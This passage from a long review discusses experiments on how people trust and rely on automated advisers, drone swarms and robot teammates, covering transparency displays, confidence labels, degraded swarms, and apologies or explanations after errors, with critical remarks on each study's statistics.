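That loss is small, and removing the recommendations would have caused a larger loss than it prevented. The extra information improved people's choices significantly only when it came with a recommendation. The participants had chosen correctly on 86% of their practice missions without help, so on average a person with the aid did better than either the person or the aid alone.

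### Confidence labels, reminders and a choice of display

A fuller display had not helped people reject wrong advice, so the group tried to direct people's attention to the recommendations that most needed checking. On every mission, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft told 67 of their 131 participants whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They explained in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate.

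The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and they did not make the fuller display more useful. But people did pay attention to them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, people decided more slowly and rejected more of both its right and wrong advice, but they did not get better at telling the two apart.

The military cadets' decisions, by contrast, improved greatly with confidence percentages. The main reason is probably that low confidence meant different things in the two tasks. In the cadets' second town, the robot's least confident verdicts were all wrong, while the vehicle aid's "somewhat confident" advice was still right 60% of the time.

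The two labels appeared equally often, so an operator who accepted every recommendation would have been right on 75% of missions. One who accepted only the highly confident advice and rejected the rest would have been right on 65%, the average of 90% and 40%. The label alone could therefore justify checking a recommendation but not rejecting it. In the scouting game, by contrast, moderate doubt about an all-clear justified wearing the gear.

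Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft make a similar point about a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy. Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest that labels may be more useful to people who are busy with a second task and have less time to check.

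*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested another approach, in which participants whose trust was inappropriate received a reminder to take their time and check the display carefully. The reminders did not show which recommendations were wrong, and they did not make participants' decisions more accurate or increase the benefit of the high display. The high display again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

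Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, instead let operators choose the display. They reasoned that people who ask for information are more likely to read it. They ran two experiments, one with 73 students and one with 88, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. Each student used the low display, the high display and a version that let them pick between the two on each mission.

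Participants chose the high display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it cost them nothing. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose it and 12 always did. In the first experiment, participants chose it more often for missions they expected to be difficult, but not for missions on which a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

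Letting people choose their display did not make their decisions more accurate than giving them a fixed one. In the first experiment, people accepted 88% of correct advice with the low display, 92% with the high display and 91% when they could choose. Correct rejections of wrong advice did not differ significantly in either experiment. Bias towards agreeing was stronger with the high display (−0.48) and with a choice (−0.42) than with the low display (−0.30). Choosing increased workload in the first experiment but not in the second.

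Even the fixed high display did not significantly improve overall discrimination in these two experiments, perhaps partly because people needed practice with it. In the second experiment, people who used the high display in the last of three blocks discriminated better than those who used the low display in that block (d = 0.60), but there was no such difference in the first block. An army that tests a detailed display for an hour could therefore underestimate its benefit.

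Tatasciore and colleagues then combined six of the group's experiments. On average, high transparency led participants to accept right advice more often, but it did not change how often they rejected wrong advice. Participants were also better at telling right advice from wrong, more trusting and more biased towards agreeing, and they decided faster with a lower workload. The combined result is stronger evidence than any single experiment that high transparency mainly prevents disuse, at least among students new to the task.

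The average may hide differences between people. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that transparency improved decisions only for people who were better at controlling their attention. If that holds for trained operators, a display that helps in testing may not help some of its users.

### The IMPACT experiments

US experiments on a similar problem gave more encouraging results. In the IMPACT project, an operator manages several different uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent that proposes plans. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that varied how much the agent revealed about its plans while participants gave orders to the vehicles.

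According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, the Army Research Laboratory concluded from these experiments that transparency helped people accept correct plans and reject incorrect ones. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports better calibration for IMPACT and the Autonomous Squad Member together. IMPACT provides stronger evidence of better calibration because people only watched the squad robot.

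The results may differ from Western Australia's because operators could see different information without the agent's explanation. The Australian map always showed the figures needed to work out the answer, so even people with the low display could catch errors if they did the sums. An explanation can improve rejections more when operators have no other way to check a plan. The two projects also differed in their displays and in the complexity of the operator's job, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

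IMPACT also tested an agent that could report uncertainty about a particular input, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that such information, alongside a transparent display, can help people accept correct advice. Unlike an overall confidence label, it shows the operator which input is uncertain.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies of displays based on the SAT model. Greater transparency raised trust up to a point, but adding information about the agent's uncertainty did not raise it further. People's performance and calibration improved without a clear increase in workload.

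### Checking alerts about attacks on drones

Conversational explanations may carry a greater risk of misuse. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 57 people with experience of AI audited 20 verdicts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. Fourteen of the verdicts were correct and six were wrong. The researchers included errors made with high confidence and correct verdicts made with low confidence, so that participants could not simply follow the confidence figures.

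One group saw only the verdict. A second could explore dashboard charts that showed, for example, which measurements had most influenced the verdict. The third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence. The last three rows of the table are estimates, calculated from the published averages with the formula for caught errors. That formula assumes each audit was a choice between two options.

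| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Errors caught | ≈30% | ≈30% | ≈20% |
| Errors a random overrider would catch | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| Correct verdicts rejected | ≈24% | ≈7% | ≈7% |

The dashboard produced nearly the same pattern as the Australian displays. People rejected far fewer correct verdicts and caught about as many errors as before. People with the chatbot rejected equally few correct verdicts but seem to have caught fewer errors. Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two almost equally (4.23 against 4.20).

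Nguyen and colleagues emphasize relative self-reliance, or how often people kept a correct first answer when the software was wrong. It fell from 57% with the verdict alone to 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. These figures make the dashboard look worse than the estimates above do. The two results can both be true if the dashboard led some people to abandon correct answers but helped others spot errors they had missed at first.

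The researchers suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking the data, but the comparison between chatbot and dashboard included too few people to establish that. With about 19 people in each group, the 18-point difference in self-reliance has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 points in the chatbot's favour to 43 points against it. Self-reliance was lower in the chatbot group than in the verdict-only group by a much larger margin, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

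Nguyen and colleagues propose making operators check the software's advice before they can agree with it, for example by matching its claim to a trend in one of the charts. This goes further than the reminders that failed in the vehicle task, because it requires a specific comparison. It would also slow down every correct decision, and with a 90% reliable aid, at least nine in ten checks would find nothing wrong with the advice.

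## Drone swarms: trust built on reliability and trust built on transparency

The vehicle operators in Western Australia could check each recommendation against a map, but someone supervising a drone swarm usually has much less information to judge by. A swarm is a group of robots, sometimes hundreds, each following simple rules for responding to its nearest neighbours. The group's behaviour emerges from these local responses, so it can't be explained by looking at any single drone, and the operator may see only one recommendation from the whole group.

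In an invented example, nine drones inspect an object and vote on whether it is a target. Each drone is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 90% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time when the vote is five to four. A unanimous verdict is almost certainly right. About a quarter of the votes would be five to four, and these would produce about three-quarters of the swarm's wrong verdicts. An operator who sees only the word "target" cannot tell which verdicts are doubtful. Showing the vote count would help the operator decide which ones to check, but the operator would still need other evidence to reject a verdict that is 70% likely to be right.

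Operators may not learn much about a swarm's performance by watching it. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* describes user studies in which people used a swarm to search for targets, either steering it themselves, sharing control with a search algorithm or leaving control to the algorithm. They tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics because they could not clearly see how well it was performing.

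*Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. In 20 trials with a swarm that ran a cloakroom, performance and reliability influenced novices' trust more than whether the robots moved in a grid or more organically. However, the researchers kept performance the same for both kinds of motion, so the study is weaker evidence for the importance of performance than for the small effect of motion. A cloakroom customer can probably tell whether the service has worked, which is harder for someone searching unknown ground.

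The number of drones is another difficulty. Even trained air traffic controllers can manage only about a dozen aircraft at once, according to *The road forward with swarm systems*. *Towards applied swarm robotics* attributes much of regulators' and operators' reluctance to uncertainty about how swarms will behave and the lack of transparency in their collective decisions.

### A more reliable swarm and its uncaught errors

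In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) had 32 people supervise a swarm of drones that searched for objects to collect. The swarm recommended whether to collect each potential target, based on what its drones had sensed. The researchers varied how reliable the recommendations were and compared each person's trust and decisions across reliability levels.

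People relied on the swarm more when it was more reliable. They correctly accepted more of its advice but correctly rejected less of it. Reliability had no significant effect on how quickly they responded.

The fall in correct rejections is informative only if measured as a share of the swarm's wrong recommendations. A more reliable swarm makes fewer errors to reject, so correct rejections would tend to fall anyway as a share of all decisions. If people rejected a smaller share of the errors, they had become more inclined to agree with the swarm, not simply better at judging its advice.

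Such a shift can still be sensible. The two hypothetical operators below are equally good at telling right advice from wrong (a *d′* of about 1.1), but one is more inclined to accept advice.

| | Cautious operator | Accepting operator |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 60% | 43% |
| Correct decisions with a 60% reliable swarm | 72% | 71% |
| Correct decisions with a 90% reliable swarm | 78% | 85% |

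With the 90% reliable swarm, the accepting operator makes more correct decisions despite missing more of the swarm's errors. This comparison weights all mistakes equally. Collecting a worthless object wastes a trip, but if the swarm were choosing targets for an attack, accepting one wrong recommendation could do far more harm than rejecting several right ones.

### How trust can carry the effect of reliability

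Hussein and colleagues also wanted to know whether reliability changes people's reliance by changing their trust. Earlier experiments had disagreed about this. The researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which divides an effect into a part that passes through a third variable and a part that does not:

**total effect = direct effect + (a × b)**

Here *a* is how much higher reliability raises trust, and *b* is how much reliance rises with each extra point of trust when reliability stays the same. Suppose a more reliable swarm raises trust by 1 point and acceptance of its advice by 10 percentage points. If acceptance is 6 percentage points higher for each extra point of trust at a given level of reliability, trust accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points. The other 4 are the direct effect, which might come partly from people who accept more advice out of habit without reporting more trust.

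In the analysis, trust accounted for a significant part of the effect. Hussein and colleagues conclude that trust can help predict how much people will rely on a swarm, and that it is not "a mere by-product of the interaction".

It is safer to say that trust predicts whether people accept the swarm's advice than that it causes them to, because the researchers controlled the swarm's reliability but not people's trust. Someone who notices that the swarm is doing well might both report more trust and accept more advice, even if trust has no effect on acceptance. A stronger test would change trust while keeping the swarm the same, for example by giving people different accounts of its past record. Trust can also fail to predict behavior in other tasks. The military cadets more often followed the robots that gave no confidence statements, although they trusted those robots less.

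### Two sources of trust

A trust questionnaire cannot show why an operator trusts a drone swarm. One operator may give the swarm 6 out of 7 because it has been right all morning (*reliability-based trust*), and another may give it the same score because its display shows what the drones have detected (*transparency-based trust*). The difference could matter when the swarm makes a mistake. A good record encourages both operators to accept the swarm's advice, but only the display can show that a particular recommendation is doubtful.

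In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) studied this distinction with 32 people who worked with a swarm whose reliability and transparency varied across conditions.

| Associated with | Reliability-based trust | Transparency-based trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the swarm | Higher | Higher |
| Response time | Shorter | Shorter |
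| Correct rejections | Fewer | More |

Both kinds of trust were therefore associated with quicker decisions and more reliance, but one was associated with more correct rejections and the other with fewer. A team that measured only trust and reliance could mistake one kind of trust for the other.

The shorter response times are consistent with the mediation experiment, which found no significant effect of reliability on speed. Trust and speed can be linked even if changing the swarm's reliability affects speed too little to detect. Operators may decide faster because a clear display makes the evidence easy to read, or because they trust the swarm's record and have stopped checking.

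The researchers recommend transparency whenever people need to take part in a swarm's decisions, "especially when swarm reliability is high." This is plausible, since high reliability makes people less likely to reject errors and transparency might counteract this. But the abstract reports the links with correct rejections as correlations, which cannot establish that transparency helps most, or at all, when reliability is high. That would require comparing how many of a swarm's errors people catch with and without transparency, for both a highly reliable swarm and a less reliable one.

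It is also unclear whether trust itself helps people catch errors. A good display could help them catch errors and separately make them trust the swarm more. Transparency-based trust would then correlate with correct rejections without causing them, and raising trust in some other way, such as with a friendlier voice, would not help. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) write in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* that transparency-based trust "increased" correct rejections, a causal claim that a correlation does not establish.

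The vehicle experiments provide little support for the recommendation. A fuller display did not detectably reduce misuse of a 90% reliable aid, although those operators could also check the map.

### Swarms with failing members

A swarm can lose many of its drones, which researchers call *degradation*, and still do its job, so its reliability can differ from that of its members. According to *system-wide trust theory*, people who see one part of a system fail tend to lose trust in all of it, including the parts that still work.

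*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which people watched recordings of swarms searching for targets. The more robots had failed, the less people intended to rely on the swarm in future. Those people could not control the swarm and had no money at stake, so Hamdan and colleagues designed an experiment that gave participants both control and a financial stake.

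In that experiment, 23 people worked with a simulated swarm of 256 robots and earned ten cents for each target it found. One minute into each three-minute search, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed. Participants could then change the swarm's direction once, at any time, or leave it alone. The researchers treated a longer wait as a sign of greater reliance. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

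| Robots that failed | Trustworthiness | Intention to rely | Average wait before steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 s |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 s |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 s |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 s |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 s |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 s |

None of the three measures differed significantly between the levels of failure, but this is weak evidence that failures don't matter. The COVID-19 pandemic cut the study short, and the researchers say it had too few participants. The ratings mostly fell as more robots failed, as the researchers had predicted. The statistical test looked for any difference among the six levels and ignored their order, so it was less sensitive to a steady decline than a test for a trend.

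The time participants waited before steering the swarm was also a poor behavioural measure of trust. It had almost no correlation with trustworthiness (r = −.01) or intention to rely (r = −.10), and it varied greatly. A participant might steer early because they had lost trust in the swarm, or because it was heading away from an unexplored area.

Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) returned to the question in an online experiment, reported in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*. Participants intended to rely less on swarms with more failed members, even after the researchers accounted for how many targets the swarms had found. Participants also thought the more degraded swarms were less cohesive and worse at avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring the ground.

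This could be disuse if people abandon a swarm that still works well. But trusting a damaged swarm less may be reasonable even when it has found as many targets as an intact one, because it has fewer robots to spare and the next failure may do more harm.

People may not know how badly a swarm is damaged. Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, replicated an earlier finding that people are poor at noticing when robots break away from a moving swarm and at estimating how many have left. Software that analysed how the robots clustered did better, producing clusters that correlated with the swarm's reliability. A display could use this analysis to show the swarm's condition next to its results, which would help operators distinguish a damaged swarm that still works from one that is failing at its task.

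Operators may find it easier to judge each drone separately when they can tell the drones apart. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports a US Air Force experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator. In each, they monitored four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone, but its errors did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones.

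With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and Joseph Lyons, who led it, said it needed replication. It differed from the swarm studies in the number of drones as well as in the pilots' experience. A pilot can follow four separate drones and remember which one made a mistake, but nobody can do that with 256. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities did not significantly change the pilots' trust.

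### Two people and one agent

Eloy and colleagues varied both reliability and transparency in a task without a swarm, and measured trust and brain activity. Thirty-eight students worked in 19 teams, each with two students and a software agent. Using past crime data from Denver, the teams placed pins on a map to show where the city should put its crime-prevention resources, and earned a bonus for the crimes they "caught". The two students saw data on different crimes and talked over a video call.

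In each of eight six-minute rounds, the agent placed 12 pins, which the students could move but not delete. With high transparency, the agent justified each placement and labelled its certainty "high" or "medium". With low transparency, it gave no justification and listed its certainty as "unknown". The more reliable agent had high certainty about nine of its 12 placements, and the less reliable one about three. These figures describe certainty rather than rates of correct decisions, so they are not directly comparable with the reliability of the scouting robots or vehicle aids.

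| Measure | Effect of low transparency | Effect of low reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | −0.30 (p < .001) | −0.31 (p < .001) |
| Agent's pins left in place, out of 12 | −0.34 (p = .092) | −0.32 (p = .120) |
| Time before moving a pin | −3.7 s (p = .543) | +13.9 s (p = .024) |
| Perceived performance (0 to 20) | −0.33 (p = .367) | −1.07 (p = .005) |
| Trust in the human teammate | −0.13 (p = .012) | −0.04 (p = .411) |

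Transparency and reliability had almost equal effects on trust, and neither significantly changed how many of the agent's pins the students left in place. Transparency also had no significant effect on mental demand, so there was no clear sign that the explanations were a burden. When the agent explained less, the students trusted each other slightly less, perhaps because they had less information to discuss.

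The effect of transparency on trust did not differ significantly between the more and less reliable agents. In the scouting game, by contrast, explanations greatly raised trust in the faulty robot but did not detectably raise it in the perfect one. However, even the more reliable agent in the drone study was often unsure, so its explanations still gave operators useful information.

The experiment also could not measure such a difference precisely. In a balanced design like this one, the margin of error for the difference between two effects is about twice that for the average effect. If transparency had raised trust by 0.45 points for one agent and 0.15 for the other, the difference would barely have reached significance. The experiment also could not test the link between transparency and correct rejections, because the researchers counted how many pins people moved but not whether moving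 them was right.

The brain recordings used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area linked to mental effort, was more active when the agent gave no explanations. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is linked to judging other people's intentions, was more active when the agent explained itself.

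Those results are tentative. The researchers compared 42 measurement channels, so about two would pass the usual threshold of p < .05 by chance. For transparency, four channels passed on one measure of blood oxygen and five on the other, and only one channel passed on both. For reliability, one channel passed on the first measure and none on the second, which is no more than chance would produce.

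Activity in the dorsomedial area was also higher in the 15 seconds before people moved one of the agent's pins than in similar periods when they left a pin alone. The difference was significant when the agent gave explanations (p = .01) and when it was more reliable (p < .01). This suggests people were still thinking about a fairly reliable agent's choices before they overruled it. The researchers hope such signals could eventually let a machine predict when someone is about to reject its advice. But a difference between average recordings doesn't show that a machine could predict a single decision, and a useful system would also have to determine whether the person was right to reject the advice.

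## House searches with soldiers and civilians: one wrong piece of advice

Most of the swarm and vehicle experiments averaged trust over many decisions. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, instead tracked how it changed around a single mistake, first with civilians and then with military personnel. Trust fell steeply in both groups after a drone gave one wrong all-clear. Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated how certain it was, but an apology clearly helped only with the civilians.

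A machine can give a percentage beforehand to warn that its advice may be wrong. After an error, it can explain the cause or offer an apology that expresses regret. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, calls the warning preventive and the explanation and apology reactive, and also separates messages that inform from messages that appeal to feelings. Only the warning can stop an operator from following the bad advice. An explanation can help with the next decision if the same fault might recur, but an expression of regret gives no information about the machine's reliability.

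### The search

Participants watched videos of a search through two abandoned buildings, shown from the searcher's point of view. COVID-19 restrictions had prevented the researchers from using virtual reality headsets as planned. A small drone flew ahead and reported at the start of each of the three floors whether it had detected danger.

On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of danger, and the searcher came across a laser booby trap or a safety ribbon. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but the searcher encountered a thief or a smoking bomb. The thief ran off, and the bomb turned out to be a dud. On the third floor, the drone again reported that the way was clear, and participants rated their trust before they could find out whether it was right.

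Every participant saw one drone that stated its certainty as a percentage and another that did not. The first gave 80% for its correct warning, 70% for its wrong all-clear and 75% for its last piece of advice. Half of the participants heard an apology after the error in both buildings. The message attributed the error to a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." The other half heard nothing from the drone after the errors.

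The trust scores measure average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 6, with eight statements about the drone. The figures for the separate civilian conditions are calculated from the published averages and differences.

| Group | Before the error | Just after it | After the third piece of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Civilians, no percentages | 4.43 | 2.52 | 3.12 |
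| Civilians, percentages | 4.47 | 2.95 | 3.47 |
| Civilians, no apology | ≈4.3 | 2.59 | 2.92 |
| Civilians, apology | ≈4.6 | 2.88 | 3.66 |
| All 65 military participants | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

In the military group, trust averaged 3.54 for drones with percentages and 3.35 for drones without them (p = .021). Kox and colleagues report these figures only as averages over all three measurements. The apology had no significant effect on the group's average trust (p = .228) or on the recovery of trust after the error (p = .174).

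### What the percentages and the apology did

Percentages made almost no difference to civilians' trust before the error, but after it, trust fell by about 1.5 points with percentages and 1.9 without. This is a sensible reaction, because when a drone gives an all-clear with 70% confidence, people should expect about three in ten such all-clears to be wrong. One mistake is consistent with that report, whereas it would contradict a plain "clear".

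The percentages would have been less useful for spotting the error than the cadets' percentages were, because the drone was only slightly less certain of its wrong all-clear than of its correct warning. Participants also could not act on the percentages, because the searcher in the video always walked on. The experiment therefore measured trust as an attitude but did not measure compliance.

After the error, civilians' trust rose by 0.80 points if they heard an apology and by 0.34 if they did not (p = .027 for the difference). Their average trust over the whole experiment was also higher with the apology, at 3.71 against 3.26, but that comparison overstates the apology's effect because the civilians in the apology group already trusted the drone about 0.3 points more before it made its mistake. That earlier difference could be chance, or an apology in the first building could have made people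 more trusting in the second.

One of the eight statements was "The drone cares about my wellbeing." A drone that apologizes for putting someone in danger fits that description regardless of how good its advice is. A two-point rise on this item alone would raise the average by a quarter of a point, about half of the apology's effect on recovery.

It is also doubtful that trust should have recovered. Participants had seen the drone be right once and wrong once, and they learned nothing more about its accuracy before the last questionnaire. The formula used earlier for the squad robot would have kept an observer's estimate of the drone's reliability at 50%. Kox and colleagues suggest that people found each moment without danger reassuring, which would explain why trust rose even when the drone said nothing after its mistake. If anything, the apology was a reason for more doubt, because it attributed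 the mistake to a faulty sensor without mentioning a repair, and the same drone gave the next all-clear.

### Do soldiers respond differently?

Kox and colleagues think military culture may explain why the apology did not significantly help the military group. A few of these participants said in a debriefing that it is normal to say "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation" but unusual to say "I am sorry." A machine that doesn't talk the way its team does may seem less like a member of the team.

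That account is plausible, but it rests on a few conversations. It also does not explain why percentages, which contain no apology, significantly softened the fall in trust only among civilians. The researchers mention another possibility, that an apology may draw attention to the mistake. Giving soldiers the same explanation with and without "I am sorry" would help separate these ideas.

The two groups differed in more than their profession. The civilians were aged 18 to 30 and about half were men, while the military participants were aged 20 to 49 and all men. The researchers recruited the civilians through social media and survey websites, and the military participants through the Ministry of Defence. According to Kox's dissertation, the civilian study took place in March 2020 and the military one in September. Any of these differences might have affected how people reacted to the drone's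 apology.

The apology may also have had the same effect in both groups. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other do not show that the effects differ, because the second study may have missed a real effect. The apology added 0.46 points to the civilians' recovery, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 0.1 to almost 0.9. If it had helped the military group by the same amount, a study of this size would still have failed to detect the effect about four times in ten.

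A proper test would compare the effects in the two groups directly. Kox and colleagues pooled all 129 people to check the structure of their questionnaire, but analysed the messages' effects separately for each group. If the military scores varied about as much as the civilian ones, the difference between the groups would be significant only if the apology had slowed the soldiers' recovery by at least 0.1 points; an apology that had no effect on them would not be enough.

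The evidence that percentages reduced the fall only among civilians is even weaker. The p-values were .040 for civilians and .092 for the military group, but judging by the test statistics, the effects were nearly the same size, accounting for about 5% and 4% of the relevant variation.

The military participants regained an average of 0.73 points of trust after the error, nearly as much as civilians who heard an apology and about twice as much as civilians who heard nothing. If the apology really made little difference to the military participants, they recovered well without one. That would not suggest that soldiers are unforgiving, and it would leave less lost trust for any message to repair.

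### Separating explanation from regret

The drone's apology combined an admission of error, an explanation and an expression of regret, so the experiment cannot show which part helped the civilians. The same team had tried to separate these parts in an earlier study, *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021). In it, 66 people, most of them students, each played a soldier returning to base with little ammunition. A robot teammate reported detecting no enemies, and an enemy then attacked.

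In every version, the robot said that its advice had been wrong. For some players, it also explained that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, which led to the wrong classification. For others, it added "I am really sorry," and for a third group it did both.

| Message after admitting the error | People | Did trust rise afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 14 | Not significantly (p = .199) |
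| Explanation | 18 | Not significantly (p = .142) |
| Regret | 16 | Just short of significant (p = .056) |
| Explanation and regret | 18 | Yes (p < .001) |

Kox and colleagues conclude that regret was crucial to restoring trust and that an explanation strengthened its effect. However, the players who later heard both had already lost more trust than those who heard only one, even though the game had been identical for everyone up to that point. This left them more room to recover, and unusually low ratings tend to move back towards the average anyway. By the end, they still trusted the robot less than the players who had heard only the admission.

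None of the messages had a detectable effect on whether people intended to follow the robot's advice. Willingness to do so dropped from 6.09 before the error to 4.43 after it, averaged over all four versions. The apology may have made people feel better about the robot without making them readier to act on what it reported. (The paper describes a six-point scale for this question, but an average above six suggests that it had seven.)

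In the debriefing, some participants said the explanation had reassured them by giving context, while others became more suspicious because they took it as a sign that the robot was working at the edge of its abilities. Both reactions make sense, because a soldier who is told that an enemy carried a friendly weapon learns of a particular way the robot can fail. Whether that should raise or lower trust depends on how often the situation will recur.

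The result is a poor guide to how soldiers would respond. Regret seemed to matter most to these civilians, but it is the part of an apology that the Dutch military participants found strange. They described as normal something close to an admission without regret, which was the least effective message in the 2021 study. The cadets' robots had also admitted their mistakes and promised to learn, with no clear effect on trust.

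### Explaining a change of plan

A machine can lose its partner's trust by doing something unexpected, even if it makes no mistake. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, studied this with 82 people, mostly students, who followed a four-legged robot to a supply drop in a virtual military mission. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. During the mission itself, it left the agreed route because the riverbed had dried up, which participants could not yet see.

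Half of the participants heard regular updates, including the reason for the detour, while the other half heard nothing. Trust was similar in the two groups beforehand, but just after the detour it was about 5.2 out of 7 with the explanation and 4.0 without it. The explanation prevented a loss of trust rather than repairing it later, and it did not measurably increase workload.

During training, when the robot kept to the plan, the updates had no significant effect on trust. Kox and colleagues suggest that participants already knew what to expect from watching a video of the route. The scout that was always right produced a similar null result, though people learned what to expect from its record rather than from a video. The training result also helps answer the objection that one robot spoke and the other was silent. If a voice alone were enough to raise trust, it should have done so in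 training too.

Trust also depended on whether the mission succeeded. Half of the participants learned that the short cut had saved two minutes. The others learned that there was quicksand in the riverbed and that the team had missed the supply drop. After this news, trust was 1.6 points higher among those whose mission had succeeded. Failure reduced trust by about as much in participants who had heard the reason for the detour as in those who had not, although the researchers had expected an explanation to make the drop smaller.

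In the failed missions, the robot's explanation was wrong because the river had not fully dried up. Those who had heard it still tended to trust the robot more than those who had heard no explanation, which raises a question about calibration. An explanation that sounds good at the time can apparently keep some of its effect on trust after events have disproved it.

### An explained refusal

A robot may also refuse a request because someone else needs it more. Researchers at the University of Bristol and their colleagues first studied unresponsive robots in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024). In a large room, 22 participants searched for imagined gas leaks with two real wheeled robots. The researchers cut communications for three minutes for half of the participants, and anyone who called a robot during that time saw only a message that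 it was unavailable. The participants who lost communications trusted the robots less afterwards than those whose communications worked throughout.

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) then tested whether giving a reason would help. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game in which some fires needed both the player and a robot. Halfway through, the robot declined to come. It told half of the players, "I'm busy," and the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. It returned after 30 seconds in both cases, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

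Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| | Just before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

At first, the refusal reduced trust by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason. By the end, players who had heard the reason trusted the robot almost as much as they had before the refusal, and significantly more than the other players (p = .026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to the refusal at once and think about the reason later. The robot's help with later fires probably also contributed, because it gave players evidence that the robot was still working with them.

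If explanations need time to work, the house-search experiment may have ended too early. The videos of the two buildings lasted about five minutes in total, and the last trust rating came only one floor after the apology. A slower benefit among the military participants would have gone unnoticed.

The evidence from the game has limits. "I'm busy" is curt as well as uninformative, so players may have responded partly to its tone. The explanation also showed much less benefit on a longer questionnaire that players answered before and after the game. Trust fell by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues count this as support for the explanation because only the first fall was significant (p = .047 and p = .090), but the two falls were almost the same size.

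The firefighting robot had a good reason, and the delay did the player little harm. Explaining a less welcome reason can lower trust further. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared harm from a robot's mistaken assessment with harm from its choice. According to Kox's dissertation, ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered when the robot explained that it had made an error. When it explained that it had knowingly accepted a disadvantage to its human partner, only the ability ratings recovered, and the benevolence ratings fell further. An honest explanation can therefore lower trust by revealing priorities that the operator does not share, which may be the right result if the operator needs to know them.

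### Aiming for enough trust

These experiments mostly treat a return to the original level of trust as success. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team needs only enough trust for its task, an aim they call *satisficing*. They note that research on apologies and explanations has produced mixed results and that no repair method has proved best.

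In their scheme, a team whose trust does not match the task can raise trust, for example with an explanation or a run of successes. It can also lower trust by warning people that the task may be too hard for the machine, or reduce the trust the task requires by giving a person more control. A slow robot mapping an empty building might work alone, while a person would take over from an unreliable drone flying near civilians.

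The rules of the cadets' game show that how certain a robot must be can change even when the robot stays the same. Going in without protective gear made sense only if the building was at least 78% likely to be safe. If the time penalty for an injury had been twice as long, the figure would have been 89%. A robot that was 80% certain the building was safe would have been good enough in the first case but not in the second, whether or not it apologized.

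By the same reasoning, the team could continue the house search without repairing its trust in the drone after the drone's mistake. Once the drone has reported a faulty camera, the searcher could check each room in person and use the drone only for its warnings. The team's low trust in the drone's all-clears would be justified.

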